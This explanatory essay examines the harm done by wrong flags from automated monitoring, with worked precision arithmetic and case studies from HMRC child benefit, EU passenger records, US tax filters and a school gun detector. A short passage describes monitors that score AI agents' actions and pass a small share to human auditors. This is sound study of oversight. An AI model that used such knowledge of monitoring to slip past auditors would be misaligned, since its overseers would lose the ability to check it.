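# The costs of being flagged by AI monitoring of humans and of other AIs

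## What a flag is and why many flags are wrong

AI monitoring uses software, usually a model trained on past cases, to search a large stream of people, payments or actions for the few that an organisation wants to stop. Welfare agencies use it to look for fraud, employers to look for staff who steal data, and AI companies to watch other AI systems. Many of these tools only produce flags, and the consequences depend on what people do with them.

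A flag is a monitoring system's output that marks a person, record or action for closer scrutiny. A referral sends the flagged case to a person or a second system for examination. The final decision may be to refuse a payment, lock an account, arrest someone or take no action.

People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Since about 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to check these requests for fraud. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a set level. The case then goes to a member of staff (the referral), who grants or declines the advance (the decision).

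Workplace security software often compares what an employee does with what that employee normally does. This strategy is called anomaly detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer-security researcher Stefan Axelsson explains that it treats everything unusual for the user as suspect and "worthy of further investigation". If an accountant copies ten thousand files on a Sunday, for example, the software flags the copying and alerts a security officer, who decides whether to close the alert or lock the accountant out.

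The third example has no human suspect, at least at first. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as writing and running code. A monitor, which is a second model or a classifier, scores records of the agent's actions and flags the worst-looking records. A human auditor reads those and decides whether the agent may continue. Auditors are expensive, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2024 test setup in which only 2% of records could go to human review.

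### Two views of a wrong flag

A wrong flag, or false positive, is a flag on someone or something that did nothing the system is meant to catch. On one view, a wrong flag does very little harm because it only leads to a second look, in which a reviewer opens the file, finds nothing and closes it.

The DWP defends its model largely by pointing to human review. Its staff receive a mix of high-risk cases and control cases, see no risk score, and are not told that a model made the referral. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying benefit claim. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* calls human intervention "the ultimate safeguard", and a spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* said that the tool "does not replace human judgement". These are sensible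 precautions against reviewers simply trusting the model. But the department also analyses whether the model delays payments on legitimate requests, which it would have no reason to do if a second look never harmed claimants.

The opposite view is that investigation is itself a penalty, whatever the investigator concludes. Its classic statement is Malcolm Feeley's *The Process is the Punishment* (1979), a study of the lower criminal court in New Haven, Connecticut. Feeley had set out to find which factors went with the outcomes of criminal charges, but according to Wiles, who reviewed the book, that work yielded only a chapter of largely negative results. Feeley found instead that people accused of misdemeanours and lesser felonies suffered more before the judge took up the case than from fines and prison sentences. They lost wages by missing work, paid bail bondsmen and lawyers, and wasted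 time. Even getting a free lawyer had hidden burdens, according to *El proceso es el castigo*, a Spanish translation of his chapter on the subject. Defence and prosecution often agreed that the process before trial had been enough to "teach the defendant a lesson".

Feeley concluded that defendants mostly wanted to spend less time and money on the court they had, rather than have a more formal one. By the same logic, longer and more careful reviews of flagged people may clear more who are innocent but still leave each of them worse off.

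The New Haven findings apply only partly to flags, because an arrest is much more serious than a flag and the person arrested always notices it. A benefit claimant loses no wages if a clerk opens and closes her file in four minutes, with no letter and no delay. But if her payment stops while the file waits in a queue, her position is much closer to that of Feeley's defendants. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts: whether the flag affects the person before the review ends, whether the review works, and how many innocent people go through it.

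### The arithmetic of rare cases

The number of innocent people who go through review depends on four quantities. Suppose an agency monitors 100,000 people, and 500 of them are real cases, meaning they are doing what the system is meant to catch. The base rate is the share of monitored cases that are real, here 0.5%. The system scores everyone and flags each person whose score is above a chosen level, called the threshold.

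At this threshold the system flags 80% of the real cases. That share is its recall, and the other 20% are misses. It also flags 2% of the innocent people, and that share is its false positive rate. The flags then divide as follows:

- real cases flagged: 500 × 0.80 = 400
- innocent people flagged: 99,500 × 0.02 = 1,990
- all flags: 400 + 1,990 = 2,390

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real cases. Here it is 400 out of 2,390, or about 17%. The system is therefore wrong about five of every six people it flags, even though it leaves 98% of innocent people alone.

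The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When real cases are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is close to 1, so even a small f can make the false positive term much larger than the other term. The table uses the same detector, with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and changes only the number of real cases among the 100,000.

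| Base rate | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (1 in 11) | 9,091 | 7,273 | 1,818 | 80% |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 500 | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 50 | 40 | 1,999 | 2% |

In the bottom row, the base rate is ten times lower and precision falls to about 2%, or roughly fifty wrong flags for every right one. Reviewers still face 2,039 flags, only 15% fewer than before, but find 40 real cases among them instead of 400. To get back to 17% precision, the agency would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of its current rate.

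The table includes the top row because people often plan for flags of that quality. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on payments in the main US food-aid programme, assumes that 80% of flags mark real errors, and keeps that share fixed when it varies how many errors the AI detects. That may be reasonable where errors are common. The detector in the table would need one real case in every eleven people to reach 80%. Precision figures from test sets mislead for the same reason. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that benchmarks for AI monitors contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so precision on a benchmark is weak evidence of the precision auditors will see in use.

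Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but increases misses. The number of extra misses for each wrong flag avoided depends on how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Sometimes the highest scores don't separate them at all. If 1% of harmless cases get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

### Axelsson's intrusion detector

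Axelsson worked through the same problem for software that looks for break-ins to computer networks, where real cases are much rarer than in the table. He imagined a small network of a few dozen machines that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. It has perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. So about 20 of the million records are real cases, a base rate of 0.002%.

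If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. At a more realistic recall of 70%, the share is 58%. The false positive rate matters much more than recall. At 1 in 1,000, the installation gets about 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to around 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The decline in attention that follows many alerts, most of them harmless, is now called alert fatigue.

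He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He asked designers to judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to find, rather than the number of harmless events that could have set off an alarm. When he compared published test results with this standard, several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, while a few came close to meeting it.

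Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. Nobody had good figures for how often intrusions happened, and he had no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. His argument holds even if those assumptions are quite far off. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more logs and attacks were unlikely to increase at the same pace. One remedy is not to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" that specify when to respond.

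### Airline passengers in the EU

Government figures on airline passengers show the same pattern on a very large scale. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data, known as passenger name records, to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. Software compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel, such as a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose. Staff must check every match by hand before any authority acts on it.

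In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether this system was compatible with fundamental rights. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated matching were wrong matches. The Court still let the system stand, reasoning that the errors limited its usefulness but that it had already identified passengers who posed a real risk. It added that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

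Much therefore depends on the reviewers. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court also told member states to set clear and precise rules for the review, and it barred self-learning AI from changing the matching criteria without human intervention. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match, which would leave the passenger with no effective way to challenge it in court. A reviewer who cannot see the reason for a match would presumably also struggle to check it.

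The Court took its figure from a working document by the European Commission (2020), but the Commission interprets the same numbers much more favourably. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and staff referred 0.11% of all passengers to the authorities. In 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%. The Commission calls these "targeted results" that leave nearly all honest travellers alone. By these figures, staff rejected 81% of the matches in 2019 and 84% in 2018. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, cites the failure rate as ample evidence that the method does not suit its purpose.

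Both calculations are right, but the Commission was counting passengers and the campaigners were counting matches. EDRi still draws its conclusion too quickly, because one good match in six could be well worth having if the check is brief and the good match is a man wanted for kidnapping, one of the Commission's own examples. The Commission is also too easily reassured, since even a small share of air passengers is a lot of people.

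The Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, counts 176.9 million passengers, with frequent flyers counted more than once. Database checks produced 242,427 cases and pattern checks another 4,615. Staff had to open each case, and they confirmed 100,406 and passed them on. The other 146,600 or so, about 59% of the cases, failed review. That rate is a clear improvement on the earlier EU figures, and the failed cases came to only 0.08% of passengers.

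"Confirmed" means less here than it sounds. Of the cases passed on, 76,204 concerned alerts for objects rather than people, and the government has no record of what came of them. In 12,819 cases, about 5% of what the software had produced, border police and customs met a passenger and established that he or she was the wanted person. Precision is therefore 41% if every case passed on counts as real and 5% if only these identified passengers do, so a precision figure is clear only if it comes with the definition used.

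### What a low false positive rate leaves out

The false positive rate is the probability that the system will flag someone who is innocent. An official reviewing a flagged person needs to know the system's precision, which is the probability that a flagged person is a real case. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. This surprises most people, and Axelsson admits that it surprised him.

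A flag is still useful. In the example of the 100,000 people, a flagged person is about 33 times as likely to be a real case as a person picked at random. That is a fair reason to read the person's file but a poor reason to freeze their account, because freezing every flagged account would cut off five innocent people for each real case, and fifty if the base rate were ten times lower. How to treat a flagged person depends on the flag's precision and on how much harm the treatment does when the flag is wrong, neither of which can be worked out from the false positive rate alone.

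Even the mildest treatment may count as a harm. The CJEU holds that giving personal data to a public authority interferes with a person's rights even if it causes no inconvenience. The Commission, while defending the system, accepted that a false positive is more intrusive than mere storage, because stored data never come to the attention of the unit's staff. A person can therefore have a complaint without having lost any money, though neither point establishes how large the harm is, and the harm from a silent check that lasts a few minutes may well be small.

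A rate of wrong flags can also look low because it is counted per event, as Axelsson's was, while each person generates many events. If a workplace system wrongly flags an innocent employee on 0.1% of working days, and the errors fall at random, about 22% of innocent employees will get at least one wrong flag over a year of 250 working days. In practice, errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who shares a name with someone on a watch list. That passenger could be wrongly matched again on the next flight.

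## Tracing what happens to a person after a flag

To count the harm of a wrong flag, an organisation has to trace its effects from the moment the software produces it until someone closes the case. At each step it should note who acts, what changes for the flagged person and how many days pass. The most important steps are usually those that happen before a reviewer looks at the case and those the person has to take to be cleared. The trace should also cover what remains on file afterwards.

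The written procedure is a good place to start, but it rarely covers everything that happens after a flag. Staff forward alerts to colleagues, letters arrive late, and people give up halfway through a form. Following some real cases from start to finish also helps.

### Child benefit and the flight records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may hear nothing from a family until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after the family emigrates. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find such families with flight records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared claimants' details with airline data and returned the names of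 those who seemed to have spent 12 weeks or more abroad. This matching involved no learned model, but that made little difference to the families, because a match led to a referral just as a high risk score would.

Airlines send these records before departure, so they include people who booked and never flew. Border data on people leaving might have corrected the mistakes, but Britain collects none. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records were only a starting point for enquiries and could not settle where anyone lived.

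HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff looked up the matches in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped anyone who seemed to have kept a job in the UK. HMRC then stopped paying the remaining 3,656 claimants and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It found 2,245 of them ineligible, but the other 1,411, nearly four in ten, had been entitled to the money all along. HMRC nonetheless took the high share of ineligible claims as support for stopping payments first and asking afterwards.

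HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full rollout in August 2025, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. The payroll check takes some judgement, since a company director or someone with an occupational pension can appear on the payroll while living abroad. HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, so that it came after payments had stopped. Staff made this decision at a workshop, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

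At the same workshop, they lengthened the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The new version had 14 pages and 73 questions, and HMRC did not test it on anyone. HMRC believes most of the claimants received this version. The third change was accidental: the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, so some families had to explain an absence that ended before their child was born. HMRC noticed the mistake only after the rollout had begun.

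Between August and October, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every one. Families learned of the enquiry from a letter saying their payments had stopped. They had a month to send evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. If they did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit. At 2026–27 rates, the benefit pays a family with two children £44.95 a week.

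The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family flagged over a flight they never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People in Northern Ireland were especially likely to be wrongly flagged because many had flown out but come home through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border, so no airline record showed their return. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and that 744 of them (90%) were eligible.

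By mid-October claimants were phoning in large numbers, and newspapers and MPs had taken up the matter. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It ran a simpler payroll check on the cases already open and, as a result, had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone, apologised, and gave them four more weeks to reply.

As of April 2026, HMRC had found 14,156 (59%) of the 23,794 claimants eligible and 38% ineligible. The remaining cases were still open. The National Audit Office's press summary puts the number of eligible claimants at "over 8000", which appears to exclude people whom the payroll check cleared, even though they had lost their payments too. By late July, according to Marks, HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible.

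### How much the missing payroll check explains

The larger part of the harm came from HMRC's decision in both years to stop payments before hearing from the family. Most accounts of the failure concentrate on the payroll check, which would have let up to 5,327 families keep their payments if HMRC had run it first. The check did not clear the other 8,829 eligible families. PAYE doesn't record self-employed people's earnings, for example, and can't be used to clear a parent who has no job. Some of those families would have kept their payments with the pilot's 12-month search or better data on Northern Ireland. But the pilot, with its experienced staff and shorter form, had also suspended 1,411 eligible families out of 3,656.

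HMRC says it used no automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. That may be accurate, but staff acted before seeing any evidence from the families, and the human review that could have cleared them came weeks later.

The outcome figures are also less reliable than they look. HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible claims in 2025 to letting people confirm eligibility by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 59% may therefore be ineligible. HMRC has probably also judged some eligible people ineligible, because it ends the benefit of anyone who fails to reply, and an eligible parent may be too frightened or disorganised to do so. The Detail reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the ineligible findings in the pilot.

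HMRC's own estimates of how many suspensions were correct changed considerably in the meantime. According to The Detail, an internal document expected 64% to prove correct. In January 2026 HMRC told the committee that at least 71% had been wrong, and in March it lowered that figure to around 60%. Ineligible cases take longer to close, so an early count overstates the share of flags that were wrong. In Marks's figures, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% at the end of February.

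### Why the pilot has two success rates

HMRC reported that 61% of pilot cases were ineligible, while the National Audit Office gives 54%. Both count the same 2,245 claims and divide by different totals:

- HMRC divided by the enquiries it opened: 2,245 / 3,656 = 61%
- the National Audit Office divided by all the matches that staff investigated: 2,245 / 4,183 = 54%

The second total includes 527 more people, whom the payroll check cleared before HMRC wrote to them. The auditors included them to compare the pilot with the 2025 rollout, where the payroll check came late and its results are mixed in with the others. On that basis, precision fell from 54% to 38%.

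HMRC's total is better for counting harm. The 527 people in the pilot kept their payments and probably never knew about the match. In 2025 every investigated match led to a suspension. So among the people who lost money, the eligible share rose from 39% in the pilot to at least 59% in the rollout. A precision figure used to measure harm should cover only the people who reached the harmful step.

### What HMRC counted in advance

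Before the rollout, HMRC considered the effect on eligible families in an equality assessment. It expected them to make up less than 1% of all recipients and to face a "small additional administrational burden" in confirming their entitlement. It thought this compared well with asking every claimant to reconfirm from time to time.

The comparison has some merit, since regular reconfirmation would mean paperwork for 6.9 million families, and the match wrongly stopped payments to about 0.2% of them. But payments can continue while a reconfirmation letter goes out. The assessment described the burden as paperwork, and most of the families whose payments were wrongly stopped also lost weeks of income.

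The financial case left out the effects on families. HMRC expected the travel data and some smaller checks to save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The government normally asks for at least 3 to 1 from this kind of work. The ratio divides the fraud and error prevented by what the department spends on preventing it, so a parent's lost week or unpaid bill has no effect on it. HMRC estimates that the first rollout alone saved £60 million, or about £4,200 for each eligible family it suspended.

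HMRC has no data on how long it took to restore payments, so the average wait for those families is unknown. It had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November. Marks's monthly figures imply that about 1,600 families were confirmed as eligible only after December, at least two months after their payments stopped. Some of them had to ask HMRC to reconsider after it first decided against them.

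HMRC paid the missed benefit in arrears and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each, or roughly one in every 280 eligible families. HMRC cited the low total and a low level of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience.

The 51 payouts are weak evidence of how much harm the suspensions caused. To get one, a family had to know about the offer, prove the loss, and deal again with the office that had cut them off. HMRC told the auditors that payouts mostly follow complaints. Over the same months it handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, which suggests much more trouble than the payouts do. In the Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), 76% of survey respondents described claiming from other government schemes as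 distressing or retraumatising. Those schemes deal with much graver wrongs than a suspended benefit, so the figure is a poor guide to how these parents felt, but it is a reason not to assume that few claims means little harm.

### The process after March 2026

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with a different order of events. The table compares the three versions.

| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) | Second rollout (2026) |
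|---|---|---|---|
| Travel records | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payroll check | Before any letter | After payments stop | Before any letter |
| Payments stop | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
| Questions on the first form | 14 | Up to 73 | 15 |
| New enquiries | 3,656 in ten months | 23,794 in three months | 50 a week at first, then 100 |

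A family that doesn't answer the first letter now loses its payments but has another month to send evidence before HMRC decides. HMRC also no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, and it leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic. During the trial, a separate team checked every case. The low cap on new enquiries limited the damage any remaining mistake could do before someone noticed it.

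The month's notice is probably the most valuable of these changes, and it is cheap. HMRC originally forecast savings of £366 million from about 75,000 ineligible claims, or roughly £4,900 per claim. One more month of benefit costs £117 for a family with one child and £195 for one with two. Even if HMRC never recovered that money, giving notice would use up only 2% to 4% of the savings. Advice groups told HMRC that a month is still tight, because its letters can take weeks to arrive.

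Marks reported in September that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, against 39% in the first rollout. He fairly presented this as a sign that the activity still finds many ineligible claims. But it doesn't show that the travel match has become more accurate, because the new process removes people with a UK payroll record before it counts an enquiry. Excluding the 5,327 payroll clearances from the first rollout raises its figure to about 51%, so the gain so far may come entirely from the payroll check. That check still helps the families who no longer get a letter. The share could also change a lot, since five in six of the new cases are still open.

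Marks expects the scheme to save less than HMRC first estimated. HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference. The same change accidentally caused trouble in 2025, so this time HMRC plans to screen out absences that came before the benefit award. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has also opened an inquiry into how government should manage the risks of testing new anti-fraud methods (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026).

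### The Baltimore County gun alert

Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software from the company Omnilert to search school camera footage for objects that look like guns. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the company's monitoring staff review the stronger detections and forward some to the school district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it.

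On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two district safety officials and a police liaison review it and cancel it.
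- 7:17 p.m.: the school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on Allen. He and three other teenagers sued the company, the county and several officials in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that officers ordered all four to kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

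The district's reviewers reached the right answer in two minutes, but the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Most of them had no part in the review. The district says that principals get these messages only "for awareness purposes". According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which could hide the cancellation message that followed. The inspector general also found that the principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

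It is hard to blame a principal for acting on an image that seems to show a student with a gun. A student injured in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert for allegedly failing to detect the gun, and school leaders don't want to be responsible for ignoring an alert. So a cancellation has to reach everyone who got the original alert, in a form they can't miss, ideally by replacing the image. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and have staff use the company's app, where everyone sees the same thing, instead of text messages. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students want a court to stop the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for, among other things, "communicating cancellations".

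The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives, which the inspector general's figures don't quite support. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the initial detections. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police, but some of the others showed replica guns or objects that deserved a second look. As with the German passenger data, the error rate depends on what counts as a correct flag. A lower error rate would not have helped Allen once the cancellation went unread. His grandfather told The Banner that he is in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him.

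### Records that outlast the case

Some flags leave a record that other organisations can see. British banks share suspicions of fraud through Cifas, a membership body that runs a national fraud database. If a bank has good evidence that a customer committed fraud, for example by letting criminals move money through her account, it can file a marker against her even if she hasn't been convicted. The marker can stay for six years, and other members see it when she applies for an account or a loan. She may find out about it only when they start refusing her.

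The first bank's conclusion therefore serves as a flag to the next bank. Cifas members are supposed to look closer when they see a marker, not reject the person automatically. But a lender with plenty of other applicants has little reason to spend an hour finding out whether another bank made a mistake. A customer can ask the bank that filed the marker to remove it, then complain to Cifas and to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but this takes time, and the marker can still lead other lenders to reject them in the meantime.

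In AlgorithmWatch's *Flagged by the Algorithm*, the journalist Theresa Adamietz describes trying to pay for an order through Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later. The payment failed twice. Customer support told her it was a technical fault and asked her to wait. A week later she got a letter from a debt collector demanding nearly double the price.

After weeks of argument, she settled for the original amount plus €10. By then her credit score had fallen, and she says PayPal and other platforms have blocked her. This is one person's account, and Klarna's side appears only in the replies she quotes, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Anyone tracing a flag should still look for effects like these, because the organisation that raised the flag will have no record of refusals by other organisations.

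Deleting every flag would also erase the records of people who did commit fraud, which investigators have good reasons to keep. GB News' *Fraud costing taxpayers up to £81BILLION a year* reports that the National Fraud Initiative, a British data-matching programme, is allowed to keep its data for only two years, and that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee sees such limits as an obstacle.

People who are cleared may also want some record to survive. If an agency deletes everything about a wrong match, the same flight can trigger that match again next year, and they will have to prove their innocence a second time. Marks says that HMRC plans steps to prevent this for the travel data. Doing so means keeping a note that the family passed, so that HMRC can block a repeat enquiry, and making sure that nobody treats the note as a mark against them.

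### When the law treats a flag as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and specific legislation. A company that only produces scores or flags can argue that the rule doesn't apply to it because somebody else makes the decision.

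In case C-634/21, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued to the CJEU that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

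The case was about credit scores, but its reasoning seems to extend to flags. If reviewers regularly reach their own conclusions, the flag is only an input, but if they nearly always do what it suggests, having a person in the process does not help much. HMRC's first rollout would be an interesting test, since staff suspended payments by hand in all 23,794 enquiries, although the ruling does not bind British courts.

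Klarna's case looks simpler because the company told Adamietz that its decisions to forward debts to collectors "are made automatically and cannot be overridden". A data-protection lawyer she consulted concluded that this probably breaks Article 22. Adamietz had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned automated decisions for fraud prevention and credit checks but not for debt collection. The regulator was still investigating her complaint when she wrote.

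The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and monitoring people at work. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a "preparatory task" for a human assessment, such as indexing or translating files. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, reliability or finances. This rules out flagging tools such as a model that scores benefit claimants for fraud. Banks face fewer restrictions, because the list's entry on credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud.

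Where the high-risk rules do apply, organisations must tell people that they use such a system to make or support decisions about them, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for the listed uses, to December 2027 at the latest, so dates taken from the 2024 text need checking against the amended law.

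A scheme like the child benefit match might fall outside the Act even in an EU country, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as "abroad for 12 weeks or more". But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to simple data matches as well as learned models.

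## Putting a value on the harm of a wrong flag

Once an organisation knows which steps follow a flag, it can measure how much harm each one does. The table lists the seven main kinds of harm and some ways to measure them, though few wrong flags cause all seven.

| Kind of harm | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Time spent proving innocence | Hours spent on forms, visits and phone calls, including calls nobody answers |
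| Money withheld | The amount, the number of days, and whether the person had savings |
| Fees and debt | Overdraft charges, late rent, loan interest, bankruptcies |
| Stress and illness | Survey scores before and after, sick days, prescriptions |
| Humiliation or physical danger | Public accusations, searches, police call-outs, injuries |
| Damage to reputation | Credit scores, refused accounts, lost tenancies, lost jobs |
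| Changed behaviour afterwards | Later claims, purchases or visits, compared with similar people who were never flagged |

If an agency holds a payment and later releases it, the harm comes from doing without the money in the meantime. That harm may be much less than the payment or, for someone who gets evicted, much more. The average US tax refund in 2026 was $3,275, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). If the government holds that refund for five and a half weeks, the refund records look the same whether the person has savings or has to borrow. A person with savings loses about $24 in interest at 7% a year. A person who covers the rent with a $500 payday loan, at a typical fee of $15 per $100 every two weeks, pays $225 in fees before the refund arrives.

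### Tax refunds held by fraud filters

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks tax returns with fraud filters before it pays refunds. Many look for identity theft, where a criminal files a return in someone else's name to collect the refund. When a filter flags a return, the IRS holds the refund. It then either clears the return using its own records or writes to the taxpayer to ask for proof of identity.

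*The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), reports that 52% of the returns these filters flagged in 2024 were legitimate. That came to 2.4 million returns, about 1.4% of all those filed. The false positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate returns that were flagged, is also close to 1.4%, though US officials often use the term for the 52%.

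The filters used to be worse. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), an independent office within the IRS that helps people in disputes with the agency, reported that 63% of identity-theft flags and 81% of flags for other refund fraud were wrong in 2018, and that the IRS held legitimate refunds for about 40 days.

For 2026, the Taxpayer Advocate Service gives counts but no final error rate. The identity-theft filters flagged about 2.6 million returns between January and 18 April, and by then the IRS had released about 1.2 million of them, or 44%. For 887,000 of these, the taxpayer had to verify their identity first. The verification phone line received 2.4 million calls, and staff answered 19% of them. If each unanswered call took only five minutes, callers spent about 160,000 hours on them, which any measure based on completed calls would omit.

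Filters for other kinds of refund fraud flagged about 218,000 returns. The IRS had verified 28% of them by mid-April, down from 42% a year earlier. The drop could mean that the filters improved or the checks got slower.

The length of the delays is less clear. TIGTA found that the IRS processed returns within 13 days on average once taxpayers had proved their identity, but it did not measure how long verification took. The Taxpayer Advocate Service counts about 1.1 million people whose refunds came later than normal, with an average wait of about 5.5 weeks. This figure covers delays of every kind, including those caused by arithmetic mistakes on the return.

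The IRS argues that proving your identity is less of a burden than having a criminal's return go through in your name, because victims of identity theft then wait about 18 months for the IRS to resolve their case. This is a good argument, and a rough calculation can test it. By the end of 2024, the IRS had confirmed 185,000 of the returns flagged that year as identity theft. If every one of them would otherwise have led to an 18-month wait, the filters prevented about 100 million days of waiting, or 42 days for each of the 2.4 million legitimate returns flagged. The filters therefore save more waiting than they cause if the average wrongly flagged taxpayer waits less than six weeks. They probably do today, though at the 40-day delays of 2018 the waiting saved and the waiting caused would have been nearly equal.

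This calculation is crude. The IRS keeps confirming cases for months, which would raise the limit, but some thefts would never have led to a long wait, which would lower it. The calculation also treats all days of waiting as equal.

Extra flags can be less accurate than existing ones. The IRS recently widened its filters for one group of taxpayers, which the public version of the audit does not name. Flags in that group rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share of flagged returns that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. By these figures, the change caught about 71,000 more suspect returns and 114,000 more legitimate ones, so 62% of the extra flags were wrong.

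### California's unemployment claims

Stopping unemployment benefit is likely to do more harm per day than holding a refund, because the benefit replaces a person's wages, while a refund is usually a lump sum on top of other income. During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department hired Pondera Solutions to check 10 million claims. The company's software flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, and the department stopped payment on all of them without notice. At least 600,000 were legitimate, according to *The Shakedown State* (2022), an article by EPIC, a US privacy group that campaigns against such systems.

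At least 55% of the flags were therefore wrong, about the same as for the IRS filters. The harm per wrong flag was probably much greater, because people who aren't notified can't start proving their innocence until they see that a payment is missing and find out why. Assuming the average legitimate claim was worth $300 a week, the department withheld $180 million from eligible people each week the stop lasted. To put a value on the harm, one would also need to know how long each claimant went without payments and how they got by.

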